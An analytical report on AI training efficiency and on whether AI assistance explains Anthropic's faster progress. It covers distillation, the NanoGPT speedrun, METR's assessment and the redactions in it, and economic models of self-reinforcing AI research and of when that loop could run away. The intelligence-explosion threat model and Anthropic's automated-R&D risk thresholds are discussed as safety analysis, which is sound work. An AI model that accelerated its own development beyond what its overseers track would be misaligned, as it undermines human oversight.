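The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of it on the other two tests. MATH results alone would suggest that distillation reduces pretraining compute by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI guesses that the reduction across a broad range of skills is several-fold but probably not tenfold.

Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce models that reason well in many settings, because that usually takes large-scale RL in which the model learns from its own attempts.

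It is disputed how much the leading Chinese models owe to distillation. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) allege that DeepSeek used the outputs of American models to train V3 and R1, and that Moonshot and four other companies did the same for their own models.

*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that Moonshot says K3's gains came mainly from its own architecture, and that K3.1 Pro improved even after Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. This is evidence that Moonshot can make progress without fresh access to Claude, but it does not show how the company trained K3. If the allegation is true, V3's $6 million figure leaves out part of the compute behind the model, and Amodei's comparison, which relied on DeepSeek's own account, makes V3 look more efficient than it was.

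Followers also save on research because they know what works and the first developer has already paid for the failed attempts. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, despite limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1.

Denain and Wu looked for this saving in company accounts. A follower that can skip exploration should use a larger share of its research compute for final runs. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, but it falls to about 12% without MiniMax's video models, and Z.ai's share was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Followers therefore still seem to experiment a lot, although three companies are too few to be sure.

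Benchmarks may flatter followers too. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones but by eight to ten months on private ones, which developers cannot train for directly. This changes efficiency estimates a great deal. Suppose a follower uses a tenth of the leader's compute. The implied yearly gain is

10^(12/5) ≈ 250 times, if it is five months behind

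10^(12/9) ≈ 22 times, if it is nine months behind

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Low-cost models show how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls, which is called catch-up efficiency. Explaining faster progress by the leading companies instead requires knowing how much capability better methods add at the frontier. Distillation can make an existing capability much cheaper, but the most capable model has no stronger model to learn from.

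Catch-up is easier to measure because both the old and the new model exist. Measuring efficiency at the frontier would require training a model with old methods and today's compute, which no company has reason to do.

Aaron Scher's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year, published by MIRI, measures catch-up. He applied the "lines on a graph" method to capability levels five points apart on an index that averages ten benchmarks. The yearly reduction ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold across levels. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward levels with better data was 57-fold. After allowing for the method's weaknesses, Scher settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

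As a check, he compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did better than Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of reduction of about 40-fold a year. Only the newer model had reasoning training, but the two were already close in ability before post-training.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result. He argued that their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the next models to reach the same level look remarkably efficient. For example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of Scher's levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute, a difference too large to come from one week of progress in training methods.

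Scher then repeated the analysis without Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. The median stayed at 16-fold, and the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, but he thought the fall in the average was still large for removing two data points. He still thought the method overstates progress, because developers train newer models for the benchmarks and these models use more compute on each answer.

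Scher and Shah ended up disagreeing less than their first exchange suggested. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had used about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in September 2025. Scher predicted that a year later some model would match it with 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. Shah predicted 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a 13-fold reduction, but expected part of that to come from benchmarks that overstated the newer model's capability. Both thought the older estimate of a threefold reduction per year was too low for models catching up to an existing level of capability.

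The rate at the frontier could still be much lower than either forecast, because leaders have to make the discoveries that followers can copy. Scher also allows for the opposite, since better methods may matter more at the frontier than anywhere else if extra compute adds less and less capability there.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible. They all use eight Nvidia H100 chips, and the model has about 124 million parameters, like the smallest version of GPT-2. Each record comes with its code, so readers can see how much compute the winning run used and which changes made it faster.

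METR (2026) analysed the contest in April. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. Over those 22 months, that works out at

31^(12/22) ≈ 6.5 times a year

Yet Gundlach gets only 1.6-fold a year from roughly the same improvement, because he spreads it over seven years. He counts the contest gains as the product of everything researchers have learned about training such models since GPT-2 in 2019. METR's history of the contest supports this choice. Most of the first 20 records used already published methods, so contestants were catching up on several years of work in a few months.

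METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from, with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Ideas imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented for the contest 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, the invented ideas contributed about a seventh of the total speedup. METR also rated how hard each idea was to find. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times as fast, compared with 31 times for all ideas, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for the deeper ones. One contestant gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released library.

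New ideas became more common as contestants used up the existing techniques that were easy to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records came from a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. Developers later used that first new idea, an optimiser called Muon, in large models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2. Contestants were still finding deep ideas late in the contest, so there is no clear sign that they had run out.

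The contest shows that efficiency can rise a lot without larger training runs, but not that research can do without more compute, because the rules fix the hardware only for the final run, not for earlier experiments. Those experiments also got cheaper as record times fell. At $2 per chip-hour, a full run cost about $12 at the start and 38 cents by March 2026, so the same budget bought 31 times as many trials. Leading companies benefit less from this because they usually use efficiency gains to train more capable models.

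Some of the gains probably would not carry over to larger models. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has said that some of the methods are unlikely to scale, and contestants can tune their settings to one model size and one target. Gundlach found similar gains at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though they were slightly larger for the smaller model. Almost all of the gains came from using fewer operations, so they count as compute efficiency in the usual sense.

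The rules also hold the training data constant. Adding Gundlach's rough estimate for better data and better use of it raises the total gain since 2019 from about 30-fold to about 300-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. The contest does not cover reinforcement learning.

METR hopes to use the contest to measure research effort. Researchers could start an AI agent from an old record and compare its progress with that of the people who worked from the same point. But the public history lists only successful attempts. It omits the hours people spent and the compute they used on ideas that failed, so researchers cannot use it to estimate the returns to research, r.

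The same gap makes AI's contributions hard to judge. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person, and METR rated none of their ideas as deep. One agent noticed that the program had been ignoring one of its settings for months, an error that human contestants had missed. Recent human records were not clearly deeper, and the teams did not disclose how much people had guided the agents or how many attempts had failed. In July, METR (2026) repeated the warning for AI contributions to optimisation problems in general, because people mostly report successes.

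## Whether AI assistance explains Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

AI companies have fuller records of AI-assisted research than the public does, and in 2026 Anthropic let METR study some of its records. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

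METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

### METR's estimate

In an assessment published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

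The main public evidence is Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

Scores for unreleased models strengthen this result. Mowshowitz argues that they rule out a single jump in capability with Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate, which the scores for released models alone would allow. METR dated each unreleased model to when most Anthropic employees could first use it. Adding these models raised the estimated speed-up to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier system card, the testing document Anthropic publishes with a model.

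There may still have been both a jump and a faster pace. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous forum user redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the line was 1.63 times as steep afterwards as before. Allowing ten weeks for Mythos Preview to start affecting research raised this to 1.69. Both figures are within METR's interval. On dprkay's reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice that old pace only recently.

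METR's alternative analyses gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR also warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are running out of hard questions and that gains on them may not carry over to less well-defined work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, offers evidence of such a gap at OpenAI and Google. He compared the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time in real work there with the length predicted from the models' ECI scores. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

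METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, but calls this substantially uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

METR understands that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon could.

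Mowshowitz reports that METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

### What readers cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

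Readers can therefore see roughly how much faster the AECI rose, but not why METR attributes most of the change to AI. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they might separate better methods from other causes. METR quoted 11 Anthropic researchers. One favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted except for the words "non-AI factor". As dprkay points out, two others mentioned hiring, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

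METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety work. Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

### A late boost from reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation. When OpenAI began training reasoning models with RL in 2024, its scores on the ordinary ECI started to rise about twice as fast. Anthropic's scores did not speed up then. They did so only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two.

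OpenAI held the record for much of the period after the first break, so its acceleration looked like an acceleration of the whole field. Anthropic's progress later accelerated too, and it caught up. If both companies sped up once, by a similar amount, both changes may have the same cause. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, so nostalgebraist doubts that they explain Anthropic's. Anthropic may instead have sped up because it adopted large-scale RL a year after OpenAI did.

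Scores from other companies fit this account fairly well. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 150 in August 2025 to 166 in September 2026, about 15 points a year. The record had risen at a similar rate, 15.5 points a year, since April 2024. OpenAI's researchers also used coding agents heavily in 2026, so if agents alone could double the pace of progress, the company's scores should eventually have accelerated again.

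Epoch AI's scores show a period of faster progress at OpenAI, from 155.1 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. That is about 18 points a year, but the interval around each score is four to six points wide, so this is weak evidence of a speedup. OpenAI's gains from RL may also have been fading as help from AI grew, which would have hidden a second acceleration.

The argument also provides a third explanation for why METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024. If OpenAI and others sped up soon afterwards, they were already improving quickly by October 2025, so including them would lower the estimated speedup.

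Anthropic's earlier models weaken the simplest form of the theory. Post-training was already producing large gains at Anthropic by February 2025, when the reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same pretraining loss. Yet its gain of 10.5 points in eight months works out to about 16 a year, almost exactly Anthropic's old trend. RL could therefore explain faster progress after October 2025 only if Anthropic began using much more of it than before.

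METR's finding about training compute makes such an increase less likely but does not rule it out. RL compute can grow quickly from a small base without adding much to total training compute, and a company can also move compute from pretraining to RL. METR had data on compute in each area of training and may have ruled out such an increase, but its public conclusion is about the growth of total training compute.

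The finding is also compatible with Mythos Preview's jump coming from its size. dprkay suggests the model may have been on Anthropic's long-run compute trend, while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it.

Pretraining loss provides stronger evidence that RL was not the only cause. The loss in Kaplan's curve, which RL does not affect, fell about twice as fast after Mythos Preview as before, so something besides RL must have improved in 2026. That could have been AI assistance, better data, or human research that took years to produce results, which is one proposed explanation for OpenAI's similar improvement. Cotra and Denain date OpenAI's change to early 2026, so neither company's loss data explain why Anthropic sped up in October 2025.

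METR and nostalgebraist both think that factors other than AI helped start the acceleration in late 2025, but they disagree about why progress stayed fast. A boost from RL should fade once RL takes up much of the training budget, and dprkay suspects that it already does. But Anthropic's released models were still improving at about 1.5 times the old rate between June and November.

### Compute for experiments

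Ruling out training compute leaves compute for experiments as a possible cause. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to buy more compute for testing their ideas. He uses a model of Greenblatt's in which

pace of software progress = constant × L^0.55 × E^0.45

where L is research labour, including work done by AI, and E is compute for research and development. Each is more useful when there is more of the other, since untested ideas achieve little and idle chips achieve nothing.

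Allowing for the extra compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's 80%. The exponents roughly explain the difference. If labour and research compute rise by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Research compute can explain an acceleration only if it rose above its previous trend. Anthropic's compute bill rose unusually fast during 2026, partly because the company was serving new customers. The rise came after October 2025, so it can help explain why progress stayed fast but not why it sped up.

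*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no shortage of compute or data holding Anthropic back. This fits Tadepalli's argument, because if researchers had become much faster without extra compute, they would probably have had to wait for experiments. But if Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also indirectly caused the gains from that compute. The shares of 80% and under 50% may therefore differ partly because they count different things as AI's contribution.

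### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI assistance doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Her first step follows from the accounting rule. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to make up the whole difference:

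speed-up in efficiency growth = 2 + (growth rate of compute / growth rate of efficiency)

With compute growing fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold, Anson Ho's best guess, this gives

2 + log 4 / log 10 ≈ 2.6

Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3. She widens it to 2 to 3 because the acceleration may be smaller than it seems and AI may not have caused all of it.

Next, she assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the pace of research rises with the square root of labour. Making efficiency grow 2 to 3 times as fast with no extra compute would therefore take 4 to 9 times as much labour.

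The third step accounts for improvements becoming harder to find, which happens sooner when research is faster. Hiring and growing compute were enough to offset this at the old pace but not at the new one, so AI has to provide more and more help to sustain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of accelerated progress, the help required is about tenfold.

She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This has a larger effect than giving each researcher a team of ten, because teammates spend time coordinating and repeat some of each other's work.

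How much more labour is needed depends heavily on the weight given to labour. At two-thirds, the weight Whitfill and colleagues used in their appendix, making efficiency grow three times as fast takes only about five times as much labour. At one-third, an estimate of researchers' share of development costs, it takes 27 times as much. Extra experimental compute also reduces the labour needed. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its old trend implied, Cotra's initial range of 4 to 9 times as much labour would halve to between 2 and 4.5 times.

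Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes the calculation in the other direction. Its best guess is that employees working four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast. The following formula, with Greenblatt's exponent for labour, reproduces this result if efficiency provides about two-thirds of the growth in effective compute:

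speed-up in progress = 1 + 2/3 × (L^0.55 − 1)

The table applies it to METR's estimates. For instance, if AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it added 0.72 times the old pace (80% of 0.9), so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast.

| Estimate of the whole speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone, at 80% | Labour speed-up required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, a low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.24 | 1.7 times |
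| 1.4, all developers included | 1.32 | 2.0 times |
| 1.9, Anthropic's AECI | 1.72 | 3.8 times |
| 3, a high figure that would not surprise METR | 2.6 | 9.3 times |

These figures leave out Cotra's third step, so the AI assistance required by late 2026 should be somewhat higher. Even so, not every reasonable model requires a tenfold speed-up to explain METR's main result. A speed-up of around four times would be enough to start the acceleration, although when Redwood Research made the calculation, it thought Anthropic's AI was very unlikely to be providing that much.

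### Measured help to researchers

The most widely quoted measurement is code output. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting code for people to copy. It rose faster in 2026, as models worked alone for longer. The steepest rise came after October 2025, which fits METR's view that AI's share of the acceleration has grown.

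Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa tried to work out by how much in a July note for METR (2026), titled *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*. The first part of the title means that the natural logarithm of 8 is about 2. Logarithms are a common way to describe diminishing value, where each extra piece of code is worth less than the last. Suppose, for example, that researchers used to spend half their time on code, and that its value rises with the logarithm of the amount. Eightfold output would then add

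0.5 × ln 8 ≈ 1.04

to the original value of their work, which roughly doubles it.

Kwa lists several reasons why the gain might be smaller. AI may write more than twice as many lines as a person would for the same function. It may speed people up more than twentyfold on minor programs that nobody would have written before and that are worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Because they enjoy working with AI, researchers may also write code that adds nothing to their research.

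He guesses that research and development as a whole would go twice as fast if researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Greenblatt's exponent gives the same answer, since 3.5^0.55 ≈ 2. But with efficiency providing two-thirds of the growth, doubling the pace of research would make capability gains only about 1.7 times as fast if training compute stays on its old trend. That is very close to the contribution METR attributes to AI, but it requires more help from AI than Kwa's "plausibly" twofold or more.

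Anthropic's staff give a much higher number. Cotra cites informal reports of about a twelvefold speed-up from internal models, which is surprisingly close to her estimate of tenfold. The match is less convincing because people are not good at judging such gains. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Earlier METR research also showed that it is hard to get accurate answers to such surveys.

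A speed-up on individual tasks can also exceed the gain in useful work. METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in its survey on AI use. People may use AI for tasks that it does quickly but that were not worth doing before, which raises measured speed more than value. Value can rise more than speed if AI lets people do more valuable work than before.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also includes a test of whether models could substitute for its researchers. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a system called Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI, about a month's progress, but showed a big jump on the substitution test, where Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%. Model 2 was for internal use only, and Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic did not give it many general skills. If so, the AECI may understate how much the newest internal models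 can help with research.

The public version of the risk report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

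The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic told investors before its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thinks it already has.

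## How research returns enter arguments about self-reinforcing progress

METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI, which would mean that better models are already helping to produce better models. This feedback loop can accelerate or fade, depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Economists have a standard model of this problem, and people with opposite views about the future of AI often use it with different parameter values.

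### Jones's model of research

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 to explain growth in productivity, the A in Solow's method. Researchers have since applied it to single technologies, such as computer hardware and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in the same form that Whitfill and colleagues used for AI:

growth of A = constant × I^λ / A^β

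I is the amount of research input. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working on a problem at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. An earlier model, by Paul Romer, set β to zero, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep productivity growing at the same rate forever. The evidence is against this, since steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

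As before, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast for growth to be steady, which gives the returns to research:

r = λ/β = growth of A / growth of I

An analyst can therefore estimate r from two growth rates without knowing λ or β.

Automation makes A a source of I. If AI does all the research, and doubling efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, then I rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

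growth of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Every improvement makes growth faster when r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, but growth slows when r is below 1, even if machines do all the work. Full automation is therefore not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion.

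In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If each doubling requires three times as many papers as the one before, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each requires only one and a half times as many, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Even infinitely many doublings would then take only eight months, though physical limits would slow progress before that.

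The same reasoning gives a general rule:

length of each doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the one before

With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and with an r of 3 it takes 37% less time. Progress can still come in a burst when r is low. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve about 30-fold within a year at an r of 0.7. These figures ignore duplicated effort, which would bring both cases closer to steady growth.

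### How input growth changes the forecast

The growth of research inputs is an average of the growth in staff and in compute, weighted by their shares of cost. As an illustration, suppose that staff grows 2.5-fold a year and accounts for a third of costs, while compute grows 3.3-fold and accounts for the other two-thirds. These numbers are close to the estimates for leading companies. With natural logarithms,

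growth of inputs = (1/3 × log 2.5) + (2/3 × log 3.3) ≈ 1.10

which is about threefold a year. If efficiency also triples every year, then

r = log 3 / 1.10 ≈ 1.0

and the loop is right at the tipping point. If efficiency grows tenfold, which is Anson Ho's best guess, then

r = log 10 / 1.10 ≈ 2.1

and each doubling takes only 70% as long as the one before. Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth, 2- to 50-fold, gives values of r from 0.6 to 3.6.

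Capability scores cannot settle the matter because they reflect only the growth of effective compute. Compute growth affects r in two ways. If training compute grew faster, efficiency explains less of the capability gain. If experimental compute also grew faster, that smaller efficiency gain took more research. The table applies two rates of compute growth to the same capability record, with staff growing 2.5-fold a year in both cases.

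| Illustrative case | Compute grows 3-fold a year | Compute grows 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of effective compute | 12-fold | 12-fold |
| Growth of efficiency | 4-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Growth of research inputs | 2.8-fold | 4-fold |
| Returns to research, r | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Time for ten doublings after full automation, if the first takes a month | 5 months | 9 years |

Uncounted inputs have a similar effect. Someone who attributes the faster gains since 2024 to better research will calculate a higher r from the same scores than someone who attributes them to reinforcement learning compute and purchased data.

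The formula also assumes steady growth, and growth has not been steady since 2024. When a company starts to expand its research faster, efficiency growth takes time to catch up, so the ratio temporarily understates r.

### Estimates from other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues compare four ways to estimate r. The crudest divides one growth rate by the other. The more careful methods fit the whole history of A and I while allowing for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. The efficiency of the chess program Stockfish, for instance, jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

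Better statistics do not solve the problem of choosing what to measure. For computer vision, the researchers counted people who had published papers involving both vision and deep learning. A narrower count can lower the estimate of r, because a new specialism grows quickly from a small base. Counting only people can raise the estimate, because it leaves out growth in experimental compute. Often the data could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort had no effect on progress. An earlier team of economists had to drop the falling price of light from a similar study because they could not tell which research had contributed to it.

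The central estimates, as Eth and Davidson report them, fall on both sides of 1.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under linear constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (90% interval 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (programs that check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

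Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the closest to modern AI, and they cite preliminary work by Epoch AI that suggested an r at least as high for language models. They also give a rough estimate of about 4 for algorithms in general, based on efficiency on large problems improving by a median of 28% a year while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew about 7% a year. They warn readers not to put much weight on this estimate.

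Their best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the estimates in the table because they think r could be up to twice as high once it includes gains from post-training, and up to twice as high again once it includes new capabilities that efficiency figures miss. These adjustments made sense for the older estimate of threefold efficiency growth, which covered only pretraining. Epoch AI's newer figure of tenfold growth already includes post-training and by itself roughly doubles r, so applying the post-training adjustment to it would count the same gains twice.

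If a company improves its models by spending billions of dollars on better data, such as expert-written problems, that spending also belongs in I. Estimates of r that count only researchers, or only researchers and compute, are too high if data spending grew faster than the inputs they include.

### When the loop would sustain itself

Before full automation, a better model makes research only somewhat more productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore add two links to Jones's model, one from efficiency to capability and one from capability to research. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

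r × u × k > 1

Here k is the number of points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises for each unit of log effective compute, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from each additional point on the index. Research effort combines the work of people, AI agents and experiments.

The condition follows from Jones's equation. If outside inputs stay fixed, research effort rises with A^(u × k), and so

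growth of A = constant × A^(λ × u × k − β)

Growth speeds up when the exponent is positive, which requires r × u × k to be above 1.

For k, the researchers use 6.5, the slope of a line through models' ECI scores and the logarithm of their training compute. A 1% gain in efficiency is then worth 0.065 points. They set r to 1 by assuming that efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. The loop sustains itself if those 0.065 points raise research effort by more than 1%, which means that

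u > 1 / 6.5 ≈ 15%

Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The researchers found almost no direct evidence on u, so they made a rough estimate from Anthropic's staff survey. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, this gives

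log 4 / 16 ≈ 9% a point

which is below the threshold. In a July note for METR (2026), two of the researchers describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The result depends heavily on r. In the next table, k stays at 6.5 and research inputs still grow threefold, but efficiency growth varies across Ho's interval.

| Growth of efficiency a year | r | Increase in research effort needed per ECI point |
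|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |
| 50-fold | 3.6 | 4% |

The estimate of 9% is not enough if efficiency triples every year, but it is more than enough if efficiency grows tenfold. It becomes enough at about sevenfold growth, which is well within the range of published estimates.

The value of k is uncertain too. A line through models from different years probably makes k too high, and the Llama families suggest a k of about 4 on this scale. A lower k weakens the link from efficiency to capability, but it also means that compute explains less of the capability record, so efficiency must have grown faster. The two effects combine into a simpler form of the threshold:

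u needed = growth of research inputs / points a year that came from efficiency

Suppose each year the index rises 15.5 points and training compute grows fourfold. If k is 6.5, efficiency accounts for 6.5 of those points and the threshold is 17%. If k is 4, efficiency accounts for about 10 points and the threshold falls to 11%. So if more of the recent gains came from better methods, AI has to help researchers less for the loop to sustain itself.

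However, the 9% figure is probably too high because it equates a fourfold gain for staff with a fourfold gain in research. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, research effort would have risen 2.1-fold, and the figure would be about 5% a point. With an exponent of one-third, it would be 3%.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate u, based on company spending. Older research suggests that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of a model. Cunningham and colleagues convert this into a gain in research effort by multiplying it by the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents. At a 10% share, u would be only 1.5% to 3%. For u to reach 15%, at least half of research spending would have to go on agents. Companies have not published the actual share, which the researchers think is still low. However, OpenAI reported in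 July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

All of these are averages, and u is very likely rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average that starts in early 2025 includes months when AI gave little help, so it could stay below the threshold for some time after the newest models have crossed it.

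The speedup might also be only temporary after the threshold is crossed. AI may be good at improving some parts of training but not others, and the parts it cannot improve would limit overall progress. Some improvements also offer only limited gains. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double its speed.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They concluded from METR's estimates that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

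The forecasters mainly predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, previously gave a 50% chance of this before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

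The group used several methods. One extrapolates research taste, meaning judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Progress stays at its recent faster pace but does not speed up again | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | Automation keeps spreading as it has recently | Late 2027 |
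| Staff reports of AI's help | The reported speed-up keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| AI's help per ECI point | Each point adds more help than the last | July or December 2027 |
| The group's full model, matched to METR's result | Automation speeds up research further | February 2027 |

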